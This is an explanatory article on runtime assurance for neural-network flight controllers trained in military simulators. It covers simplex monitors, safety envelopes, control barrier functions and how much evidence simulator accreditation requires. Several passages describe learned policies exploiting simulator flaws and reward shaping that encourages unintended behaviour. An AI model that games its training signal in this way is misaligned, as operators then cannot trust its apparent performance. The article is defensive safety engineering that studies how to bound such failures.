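# Runtime assurance and the credibility of simulators that train military autonomy

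## Learned controllers, training simulators and credibility

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping an autonomous vehicle safe while it operates. A monitor checks each command from the main controller before it is carried out, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the command would break a safety limit, such as a minimum altitude. The method is especially appealing when the main controller is a neural network trained in a simulator, because the network can learn dangerous behaviour if the simulator is flawed. The argument is that developers need to prove less about the simulator if the monitor reliably prevents the danger.

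Flight tests of the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly, show why the credibility of simulators is a concern. In December 2022 several teams working for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested controllers on it from a programme that had begun with simulated F-16s. A safety pilot was aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". One team came from Shield AI, a company whose agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots on early flights noticed that the software closed on its target too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. Engineers then added to the training a pilots' rule of thumb that ties closing speed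 to range, and both precision and safety improved.

The discrepancy was small and pilots were there to see it, but the many simulated fights had not removed the habit. By July 2026 AI agents were also flying modified F-16s from the standard fleet, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. The programme manager whom DARPA (2026) quotes still saw "many hard questions" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it.

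### Reinforcement learning in simulation

These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A software agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns an action to each observed state. On a vehicle, the policy is the learned controller, and the simulation where it is trained is the training simulator.

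*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes one such controller, which Lockheed Martin entered in a 2020 competition between simulated F-16s. It sets aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The competition simulator gave a reward only for holding the opponent in a narrow cone ahead of the nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Because an untrained agent might never reach that position, the team added intermediate rewards, for instance for closing on the opponent from behind. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory built the simulator, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that such rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour.

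Nobody could train this way on real jets. An agent flies badly early in its training, and *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that reinforcement learning may need millions or even billions of samples. Although the dogfight simulator ran much faster than real time, some of the Lockheed Martin policies took up to a month to reach their best performance.

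### How simulator errors reach the controller

Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulator and the world the reality gap. Part of it comes from slight errors in simulated physics, such as drag, friction or the response of an actuator. Each simulated state is the starting point for the next, so these errors accumulate and the simulated path drifts away from the real one, as *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) points out. Pope and colleagues found an extreme case of this accumulation within the simulator itself. Identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one millionth when they ran on different graphics processors, probably because of rounding. At 50 commands a second, the difference sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team responded by training with truncated numbers.

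The gap also involves the information the controller receives. The AlphaDogfight agents received the opponent's exact position and speed, with no sensor noise, and DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the unrealistic features of the agents' victories over human pilots. Flight on the X-62A did not close this part of the gap. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains that the adversary aircraft itself supplies the X-62A agent's data about the adversary, as fewer than 100 parameters, whereas operational sensors could deliver megabits per second of ambiguous returns. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by copying sensor performance exactly, since that performance changes with every hardware or software change.

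Training steers a controller towards situations where the simulator's errors favour it, so those errors do not average out over millions of simulated fights. A policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all possible policies, the policy with the highest simulated score will tend to have a positive error, because training selects on the sum. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot.

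This is why good average accuracy is weak evidence for a training simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) observes that a model can be right 99% of the time and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives a measured example. Its simulators were neural networks fitted to 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall, and they were accurate on held-out recordings. When policies trained inside the single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when run in physics. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that worked. Aircraft simulators rest mostly on equations of motion and should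 fail less badly, but the selection effect does not depend on how a simulator is built.

*On games and simulators*, a paper on military command-and-control simulations, reports that developers often miss such exploitation during training and find it only when they inspect the finished policy closely.

One remedy is system identification, in which engineers measure the real vehicle and tune the simulator to match. The other is domain randomisation, in which they vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single set of values. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compared the two under a fixed measurement budget. A few real runs closed most of the gap between simulation and reality, and once any real data existed, training at the measured values beat randomising around them. That result holds for systems whose unknown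 parameters a few runs can reveal, and it applies less well to an adversary's tactics.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes how robotics teams settle on a single "validation sim" that must both support policy learning and stand in for the hardware. A controller that has learned to depend on a flaw in such a simulator will pass its test there, because the test contains the same flaw.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

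In the 1990s, long before a learned controller flew the X-62A, the US defence department issued formal policies for deciding when to trust a simulation. Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000) explain the terms in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*. Verification means checking whether the developers built the simulation right, and validation means checking whether they built the right thing. Accreditation is a management judgement that the simulation is fit for a particular use.

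The US Department of Defense officially defines verification, validation and accreditation in its Instruction 5000.61 of September 2024 (DoD, 2024). Verification is the process of determining that a simulation matches its developer's concept and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. The statement of intended use must specify the class of problem, how the user will apply the simulation, and the kind of output.

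A simulation is therefore accredited only for particular uses, and the phrase "a validated simulator" is incomplete until someone adds what for. A flight model may predict very well how much height an F-16 loses in a pull-up but be no help in predicting whether its radar will detect a target. A more realistic simulator is also not always better. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, a simple simulator designed with reinforcement learning in mind produced better policies than high-fidelity simulators did for a real robot pivoting an object. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) draws from existing practice the general principle that accreditation establishes sufficient fidelity for a declared use and does not require maximum realism.

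Training a controller is an unusual intended use for a simulator. The DoD instruction's examples are fielding decisions and trade-off studies, where a person reads the output before making a decision. A training simulator's output shapes the controller's behaviour directly, without an analyst checking it for errors first. The instruction's scope is still broad enough to cover this use, since it includes simulations that support "processes, products, and decisions".

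### Evidence in proportion to risk

Nobody can validate everything to the highest standard, and DoD asks only that the effort be proportionate to the importance, risk and impact of using the results. This idea is old. Youngblood and colleagues describe a National Security Agency scheme with three levels of validation, in which simulations that affect safety of life must be accurate all the time and others may meet a lower standard.

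The Naval Air Systems Command turned the principle into a worksheet. Elele's *Need for solid mathematical foundation for Risk-based Verification, Validation & Accreditation (VV&A)* defines the risk of using a simulation as the likelihood that it is wrong times the consequence of acting on it when it is wrong. The consequence depends on how important the decision is and how heavily it relies on the simulation. Each factor gets a rating from 1 to 3, and a matrix combines the two into a consequence rating from 1 to 5.

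| Impact of the decision | Simulation is the only method (3) | Primary method among others (2) | Secondary method (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or critical (3) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Marginal (2) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negligible (1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If little is known about a simulator, its likelihood of error gets the worst rating, 5. In Elele's worked sheets, a consequence rating of 1 then means low risk, 2 means medium and 3 means high. For a decision of marginal impact, using the simulation as the primary method instead of a secondary one raises the risk from medium to high.

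A programme can reduce the risk by gathering evidence that lowers the likelihood of error. At the bottom of Elele's scale, this requires only comparing what the simulation can do with what the use requires. Higher levels require a history of use, then review by subject-matter experts, then an extensive record of verification and validation. A programme can also reduce the risk with less effort by limiting the simulation's role in the decision, an option Elele states explicitly.

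The case for runtime assurance depends on this Navy rule, under which a safeguard can reduce the burden of proof for a catastrophic hazard but cannot remove it. Suppose the only reason to believe a jet will not hit the terrain is that its controller never did so in the training simulator. Impact and reliance are both rated 3, the consequence is 5, and the simulator needs the strongest evidence available. If that belief instead rests mainly on an independent safeguard and the simulator is secondary, the consequence falls to 3. With the likelihood of error still at 5, the risk remains high, and the programme must provide some evidence about the simulator before the rating drops to medium.

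Elele concedes that several of the ratings are subjective estimates and that some of the probabilities have no mathematical basis, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The general rule that less reliance on a simulator requires less evidence is much safer to use than the exact numbers. The claim that adding a monitor lowers reliance on the training simulator needs a separate argument.

### Safety and mission performance

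Some claims also depend on simulation more than others, even for the same aircraft on the same flight. Shield AI's requirements for the X-62A included both safety limits and performance targets. The safety limits required the aircraft to break off the engagement if it went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The performance targets required the agent to win more than 90% of the matches it started on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. A safety limit has to hold on every flight, whereas a kill rate is an average over many flights, and a simulator can support it only if the simulated opponents, sensors and weapons resemble the real ones.

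A learned controller's task performance is weak evidence of its safety, and vice versa. The agents in the early computer dogfights won five out of five against human pilots before their developers had trained them to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). One policy in the legged-robot audit stood still, so it never fell but missed its commanded speed by 0.80 metres per second.

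Reinforcement learning blurs the two, because training adds everything up into a single score. Pope and colleagues gave their agent a penalty for flying low. At height h in feet it was

r = −4 · [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]

which is close to zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost −4 at 1,200. Below 1,000 feet the aircraft lost the fight. But the network that chose between the agent's manoeuvring styles could earn up to 5 points for a good firing position. At 1,100 feet with the opponent in its sights it was still about a point ahead, 100 feet above the floor. The penalty made low flight costly without forbidding it. The version that went to the finals never broke the floor in 300 evaluation fights. An earlier version, with the same penalty in its reward, lost 7 of its 300 that way.

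A monitor that enforces the altitude floor from outside the learned controller would remove that limit from the trade-off, so the claim that the aircraft stays above the floor would depend less on the simulator's credibility. The monitor would provide no evidence about the kill rate, and for that claim the programme would rely on simulation as heavily as before unless it paid for enough real flights to replace it.

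## How a monitor can override an untrusted controller

The standard design for such a monitor, the simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty replacement could have stopped everything. The usual protection against failure was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but copies share every design error. Voting also creates what the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and nothing improves, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

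The simplex architecture lets two redundant controllers issue quite different commands, as long as both meet the safety requirements. The capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler one stands by to take over. In designs with a "safety unit", the untrusted software can communicate with the rest of the system only through that unit, which can therefore confine it to safe operation. The simplex team demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug. According to the team, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

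*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) develops the principle and questions the common belief that diverse software is necessarily robust. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer can prove that bubble sort, a slow and simple method, is correct, but cannot prove the same of a fast and complicated one. The fast program runs first, in an environment where it can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short verified routine then checks whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

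A vehicle is harder to protect in this way, because often nobody can say whether a command is the correct one. Sha's monitor makes an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still cope with the state that the command would produce. The monitor rejects the command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex and new to the aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on Boeing 747 control laws that have been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

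Such a monitor will therefore pass any command that leaves the backup controller able to recover, even if that command loses the dogfight.

### One control cycle

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16s since late 2014, performs this check with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

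With a learned controller in the pilot's place, each control cycle has four steps:

1. **Command.** The learned controller reads the vehicle's state and issues a desired command.
2. **Check.** The monitor uses the plant model to predict the state one time step later if the vehicle carries out the command. It then tests whether that predicted state lies inside the safety envelope.
3. **Pass or override.** If it does, the command goes to the actuators unchanged. If it does not, the monitor discards it and sends the backup controller's command.
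4. **Return of control.** After an override, the monitor applies a rule for handing control back, which may be as simple as repeating the check in the next cycle.

The prediction in the second step is essential because vehicles have inertia. If the monitor waited until the aircraft had left the envelope, the backup controller might no longer be able to save it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller provides the capability, but it can act on the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold. Those conditions are specific to the vehicle, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

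### The safety envelope

A vehicle can be within every safety limit and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. An aircraft in a steep dive just above its altitude floor likewise cannot pull up before crossing it.

The mathematics therefore needs two sets of states. Let x be the vehicle's state, which includes its position, speed and attitude. Let A be the set of allowed states, in which no safety limit is broken at that moment. The safety envelope E is a smaller set within A, and it must be *forward invariant* under the backup controller. This means that a vehicle that starts in E and follows the backup controller never leaves E:

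x(t₀) ∈ E ⇒ x(t) ∈ E for all t ≥ t₀

Large sets with this property are hard to find for a complex vehicle, whereas small ones are often obvious. A stationary car can remain stationary, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle indefinitely in clear airspace. Engineers call such a small invariant set inside A a backup set, B. They then use the backup controller to extend it. Write φ(t; x) for the state that the vehicle reaches if it starts at x and follows the backup controller for t seconds. The safety envelope is

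E = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B }

A state belongs to the envelope if the backup manoeuvre, started there, reaches the backup set within T seconds without breaking any limit. Predicting a few seconds ahead is enough to establish safety for an unlimited time, because the vehicle can stay in the backup set once it arrives.

A vehicle that starts in E never breaks a limit, because the monitor keeps it in E at every time step. From any state in E, the backup controller follows a path that is known to stay within the limits and end in B. One step under the backup controller moves the vehicle further along that path, and B is invariant, so the new state is also in E. When the learned controller issues a command u, the monitor passes it only if the predicted next state is in E. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes the backup command, which also keeps the vehicle in E.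 The next cycle therefore starts in E, and the same reasoning applies to it.

This proof assumes nothing about the command u, so it holds whether u comes from a well-trained network, a network that has learned to exploit a flaw in its training simulator, or a random number generator. A bad controller triggers more overrides, but it cannot take the vehicle out of the envelope.

The proof holds only if the vehicle starts inside the envelope, the plant model predicts its motion correctly, and the monitor knows the true state. Sha also requires that faults in the untrusted component cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, and that both run on time and work correctly despite the faults the designers have planned for. For example, a learned controller that crashed a computer it shared with the monitor would defeat the protection even if it never issued a dangerous command.

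Engineers can compute the envelope in advance, or the monitor can check in flight whether the predicted state lies inside it. For a simple vehicle, engineers can derive a formula h(x) that is positive inside the envelope, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so the monitor only has to evaluate it. For complicated vehicles, such formulas are often impossible to obtain, or so cautious that they exclude many safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this also copes better with changing surroundings, because engineers only have to update the simulation. However, the simulation may become less accurate as the predicted manoeuvre gets longer. It also tests only a finite number of points along the path, so a strict proof needs an additional margin to cover what happens between them.

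### A worked example: pulling up above an altitude floor

For example, an aircraft might be descending at 100 m/s towards an altitude floor. The backup controller pulls up with a constant net upward acceleration of 3 g, or 29.4 m/s². The wings must also support the aircraft's weight, so a pilot would feel about 4 g. For comparison, Auto GCAS on the F-16 uses a 5 g pull. The pull-up starts half a second after the monitor's decision, and the aircraft keeps descending at 100 m/s until then.

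Let v be the descent speed, a the net upward acceleration and τ the delay. The pull-up takes v/a seconds to stop the descent, about 3.4 seconds here. The average speed during that time is v/2, so the height lost is

v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 29.4) ≈ 170 m

The delay costs another vτ = 100 × 0.5 = 50 m. The monitor must therefore act at least 220 m above the floor. If z is the height above the floor, a descending aircraft is inside the envelope when

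z ≥ vτ + v² / (2a)

The backup set is level or climbing flight at or above the floor. The formula is the aircraft's equivalent of a braking distance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same v²/(2a) for a ground rover that must stop before it reaches an obstacle.

Because the speed is squared, the required height rises quickly:

| Descent speed | Height lost in delay | Height lost in pull-up | Monitor must act at |
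|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 42 m | 67 m |
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 170 m | 220 m |
| 150 m/s | 75 m | 382 m | 457 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 680 m | 780 m |

A monitor with a fixed trigger altitude would therefore work poorly. An altitude high enough for the fastest dive would interrupt gentle descents hundreds of metres too early, and lowering it to suit gentle descents would leave too little height to recover from a dive.

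Suppose the monitor runs 50 times a second, the rate at which Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfighter issued commands. An aircraft descending at 100 m/s loses 2 m per cycle. When it is 223 m above the floor and the learned controller commands a continued descent, the predicted height after one cycle is 221 m, and the monitor passes the command. In the next cycle the predicted height is 219 m, which is less than the 220 m needed to recover (50 m for the delay and 170 m for the pull-up), so the monitor overrides. The aircraft is then at 221 m and levels off 1 m above the floor. This assumes that the real aircraft can pull up as hard as the model predicts.

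The assumption of steady descent during the delay may also not hold. Suppose the last command that the monitor passed was a push-over that accelerates the aircraft downwards at 1 g throughout the half-second delay. The aircraft would then begin its pull-up at about 105 m/s, and the total height loss would be 238 m instead of 220 m. For the proof to cover every command, the monitor has to allow for the worst motion that an accepted command could cause before the backup takes effect.

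Engineers add a buffer for this and other uncertainties, but a monitor that acts too early is a nuisance. The developers of Auto GCAS measured the acceptable limit in a 1995 study, in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report the resulting criterion, that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work. At 100 m/s that is 150 m, so in this example the monitor could act between 220 m and 370 m above the floor. A larger buffer would start to prevent flying that a competent pilot would consider reasonable.

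### Returning control

The proof covers the override but not how long it should last. According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the original simplex design kept control permanently once it took over. That is acceptable in a factory that can wait for an engineer, but it would end an aircraft's mission at the first override.

A *latched* monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. The condition may be that a fixed time has passed, that the vehicle has reached a particular configuration, or that a human operator has reviewed the problem and approved the return. Auto GCAS is latched temporarily and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. An *unlatched* monitor gives control back as soon as the learned controller's command passes the check again.

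Unlatched switching interferes less with the mission, but it can cause chatter. The backup moves the vehicle slightly inside the envelope, the learned controller regains control and steers back to the boundary, and the monitor overrides it again. The commands may jump between two extremes many times a second, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for anyone aboard. In the pull-up example, the delay happens to prevent most of this. Halfway through the recovery, the aircraft has enough height to finish its pull-up but not to stop and start another after a new half-second delay, so the monitor keeps rejecting the learned controller's descent commands until the aircraft is almost level.

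Phan and colleagues designed rules for returning control to the learned controller without frequent switching. One rule simulates the vehicle under the learned controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if no override would occur in that time. A simpler rule waits until the vehicle is a chosen distance inside the boundary. As long as the forward check stays in force, a poor return rule can reduce performance but not safety, because the monitor can override again in the next cycle.

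### Altering a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command even when a small correction would do. If a learned controller turns slightly too tightly towards a boundary, for example, widening the turn may be enough. Adjusting the command in this way is called filtering. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed one. The filter would keep the wingman from colliding with its leader or leaving the permitted area.

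The usual mathematical tool is the *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the envelope and zero on its boundary, with the further property that some available command can always keep it from becoming negative. Suppose that the plant model has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the vehicle moves by itself and g describes the effect of the command u. In each cycle the filter receives the learned controller's desired command u_des and solves this problem:

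minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all available commands u

subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first line selects the command closest to the desired one. In the second line, the term with ∇h is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero when h is zero. Deep inside the envelope, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly and the filter rarely changes the desired command. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h may not fall and the vehicle cannot cross. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, which makes the problem a quadratic programme, so solvers find a solution whenever one exists.

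The pull-up example shows what this filter does. Ignore the delay for simplicity and take h = z − v²/(2a) for a descending aircraft, which is the height left over after a full pull-up. Let u be the commanded net upward acceleration and let α(h) = kh, with k a constant that the designer chooses. The rate of change of h is −v + vu/a, and the constraint becomes

u ≥ a(1 − kh/v)

Suppose that k is 1 per second and the learned controller commands a steady descent at 100 m/s, so u_des is zero. The filter does nothing above 270 m, because h is more than 100 m and the required acceleration is negative. If the aircraft were still descending at 100 m/s at 220 m, the filter would require a pull-up of 1.5 g, and at 170 m it would require the full 3 g. The filter intervenes earlier than a switch would, and its correction grows gradually. The required acceleration never exceeds 3 g inside the envelope,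 so an acceptable command always exists. The safety guarantee again does not depend on the learned controller, because u_des appears only in the cost and not in the constraint.

The height z alone would not work as h, because its rate of change is −v whatever acceleration u the filter commands at that instant. The constraint would then not contain u, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. Including the term v²/(2a) brings u into the constraint and reserves enough height for the pull-up. For a real aircraft, which has many more state variables, the main obstacle to using the method is finding a suitable h that does not exclude too many safe states.

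Engineers can avoid searching for a formula by having the filter simulate a backup manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a method in which the backup might turn the aircraft away from a forbidden region. The filter computes the resulting path and allows only commands that keep such an escape available. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a related design, which blends the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller, has flown on the X-62A.

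Sources disagree about whether filters eliminate chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they do, because their commands vary smoothly, though they require more computation. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering among the disadvantages of filters. The pull-up formula suggests one way both could be right. With k at 1 per second, the required acceleration rises from zero to 3 g over 100 m of height. With k at 10 per second, the same rise happens over 10 m, which the aircraft covers in about a tenth of a second. A designer who chooses a large k so that the filter intervenes less ends up with something close to a switch.

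The two methods can also work together. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a filter could handle small violations by restricting individual actions, while the system would switch to the backup for more serious problems, such as the failure of an assumption the monitor relies on.

### Enlarging the envelope with several backups

The learned controller can use only the states from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup means a small envelope and frequent overrides. Providing several backup manoeuvres can enlarge the envelope, because a state is then acceptable if at least one of them works. Hobbs and colleagues note that the F-16's ground collision avoidance system has one manoeuvre, while its counterpart for mid-air collisions evaluates nine. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre remains available and engage it just before it would also fail.

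Jäger and colleagues apply the idea to mobile robots that follow a path. Their monitor computes the safe region for the current situation as the robot moves and can switch between backup controllers during a recovery. The monitor kept the robot safe when the team injected faults and when the main controller was a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

Each added backup must also be verified, and backups can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, one backup may call for a climb and another for a turn. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground but still cross the geofence. An integrated monitor can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

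### Verifying the plan in flight

The classic design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) states that there is no direct method for constructing such a controller for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. It proposes an alternative that leaves both controllers unverified and checks a specific plan in every cycle.

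The monitor always stores one plan that it has already found to be *permanently safe*. Such a plan is a sequence of commands that keeps the vehicle within its limits while the sequence runs and for as long as the vehicle repeats the last command afterwards. For a group of aircraft, the plan might end with each one flying its own circle, clear of the others. Each cycle then proceeds as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a single command.
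2. The backup controller constructs a candidate plan that begins with that command and continues with an escape.
3. The monitor checks the candidate with the plant model. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan, and otherwise the stored plan remains.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the vehicle and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only command left.
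5. The vehicle moves to its next state.

The invariance argument still holds when a stored plan replaces the envelope. At every moment the monitor has a plan that is safe from the current state, and it replaces that plan only with another safe one. The vehicle is therefore safe whatever either controller produces. It is also safe if the check takes too long, because the monitor can continue with the stored plan. Engineers still have to trust the monitor, the plant model and the vehicle's initial plan.

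A monitor that rejected every candidate would satisfy this theorem, but the system would be useless because the vehicle would carry out its initial escape plan and never begin its mission. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the learned controller keeps full control under three conditions: each of its commands must leave a safe continuation available, the backup controller must find one whenever it exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. These conditions are strong, and a real system that falls short of them loses performance but remains safe.

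The team tested the design in a simulation of F-16s that used neural networks to avoid one another. When the networks had direct control, two aircraft collided. With the monitor in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle from different sides while staying 1,500 feet apart, moving like traffic on a roundabout. None of the controllers contained a rule for this pattern. It arose from the monitor's repeated checks on the networks, which still occasionally produced unsafe commands.

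The drawback is the computation required during flight. If the vehicle's motion is uncertain, the monitor has to calculate every state the vehicle could reach, not just a single path. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that whether their design is practical depends on how quickly computers can do this.

### Retraining the controller after an override

The designs described so far do not change the learned controller, so a network that makes a dangerous mistake will repeat it in the same situation and have to be overridden again. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex trains the network during each override. While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands that the vehicle does not carry out. A simulation predicts the state each command would have produced one step later, and the training algorithm penalizes the command if the backup could not have recovered from that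 state. The updated network takes over again once a return rule is satisfied.

Whether a network learns to avoid dangerous commands depends heavily on how its training treats the monitor's overrides. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and a million training steps. In one method, the monitor replaced each dangerous command with a safe one, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the dangerous command itself, together with a large penalty. When the team ran the trained networks from 1,000 random starting positions, those trained on replacements issued a dangerous command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. Training only on the corrected commands doesn't teach a network to avoid the mistakes that the monitor corrects.

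The monitor would still keep a network of the first kind safe, but it would override the network constantly, and the network might seldom complete its task. The penalty method reduces overrides but reintroduces a simulation into training. Errors in that simulation can make the network perform worse. They weaken the safety guarantee only if the monitor's plant model contains the same errors, because the monitor checks the retrained network's commands the same way it checked the old network's.

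## The argument for asking less of the training simulator

Because the monitor's guarantee does not depend on the learned controller, a programme could use it to justify asking for less evidence about the training simulator. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The safety envelope's guarantee holds on the real vehicle as well as in the plant model.
2. The monitor and backup controller do not fail along with the learned controller, and the learned controller does not call on them more often than they can bear.
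3. Engineers can write every hazard that matters as a safety limit that the monitor can check.
4. The evidence that an authority should ask of a simulator depends on what rests on it.

On this argument, errors in the training simulator can reduce the vehicle's performance but not its safety, so developers need to provide less evidence that the simulator is credible.

Suppose a training simulator overstates how hard an F-16 can pull up. A controller trained there will dive too low before it recovers. The monitor uses its own plant model to calculate the height needed for recovery and interrupts the dive, so the aircraft loses its firing position. If the simulator understates the pull-up, the controller breaks off its dives too early and misses chances, and the monitor may never act. Both errors lose fights, but the aircraft stays above its altitude floor.

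Premises 1 to 3 rule out the ways a simulator error could still lead to an accident. The plant model might overstate the pull-up too. A faulty altimeter might mislead both the controller and the monitor. A badly trained controller might need rescuing so often that even a backup that rarely fails would probably fail eventually. The controller might also shoot at a friendly aircraft without breaking any flight limit. Premise 4 concerns evidence and is already policy at DoD and the Navy, which both scale validation effort to the risk of relying on the simulation.

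### Arguments about verifying the controller

Advocates of runtime assurance have mostly argued that it reduces the need to verify the controller. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded a three-year programme on runtime assurance because, according to Schierman, DeVore and Richards in *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, existing methods cannot bring highly complex autonomous systems up to the level that certification requires. An earlier study from the laboratory, *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), explains that the usual approach is to test every possible situation before a system enters service, which is impossible for software that adapts or has a nearly infinite number of states. If engineers can prove bounds on the system's behaviour while it runs, they may be able to rely less on testing beforehand,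 "shifting the analysis/test burden to the more provable run time assurance mechanism". On this account, the burden moves to the monitor, and the bounds must cover every known failure mode.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) make a bolder proposal for drones in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*. They address "non-pedigreed" autopilots, whose inner workings nobody has verified. Formal verification for every type of vehicle and every use would generally cost too much, so they propose a simplex architecture that would let a commercial autopilot or a neural network fly without being formally verified itself. In their experiments with a six-rotor drone, recovery means cutting the thrust and opening a parachute, so every intervention ends the mission.

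Interventions can be less disruptive than that. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) describes a safety system that can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the learned component more time to improve its estimate.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. A team could therefore retrain a network every week under the same safety proof. They describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that already works roughly this way, where outside users submit programs over the internet to control a group of small robots. The operators could not realistically verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands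 to prevent collisions.

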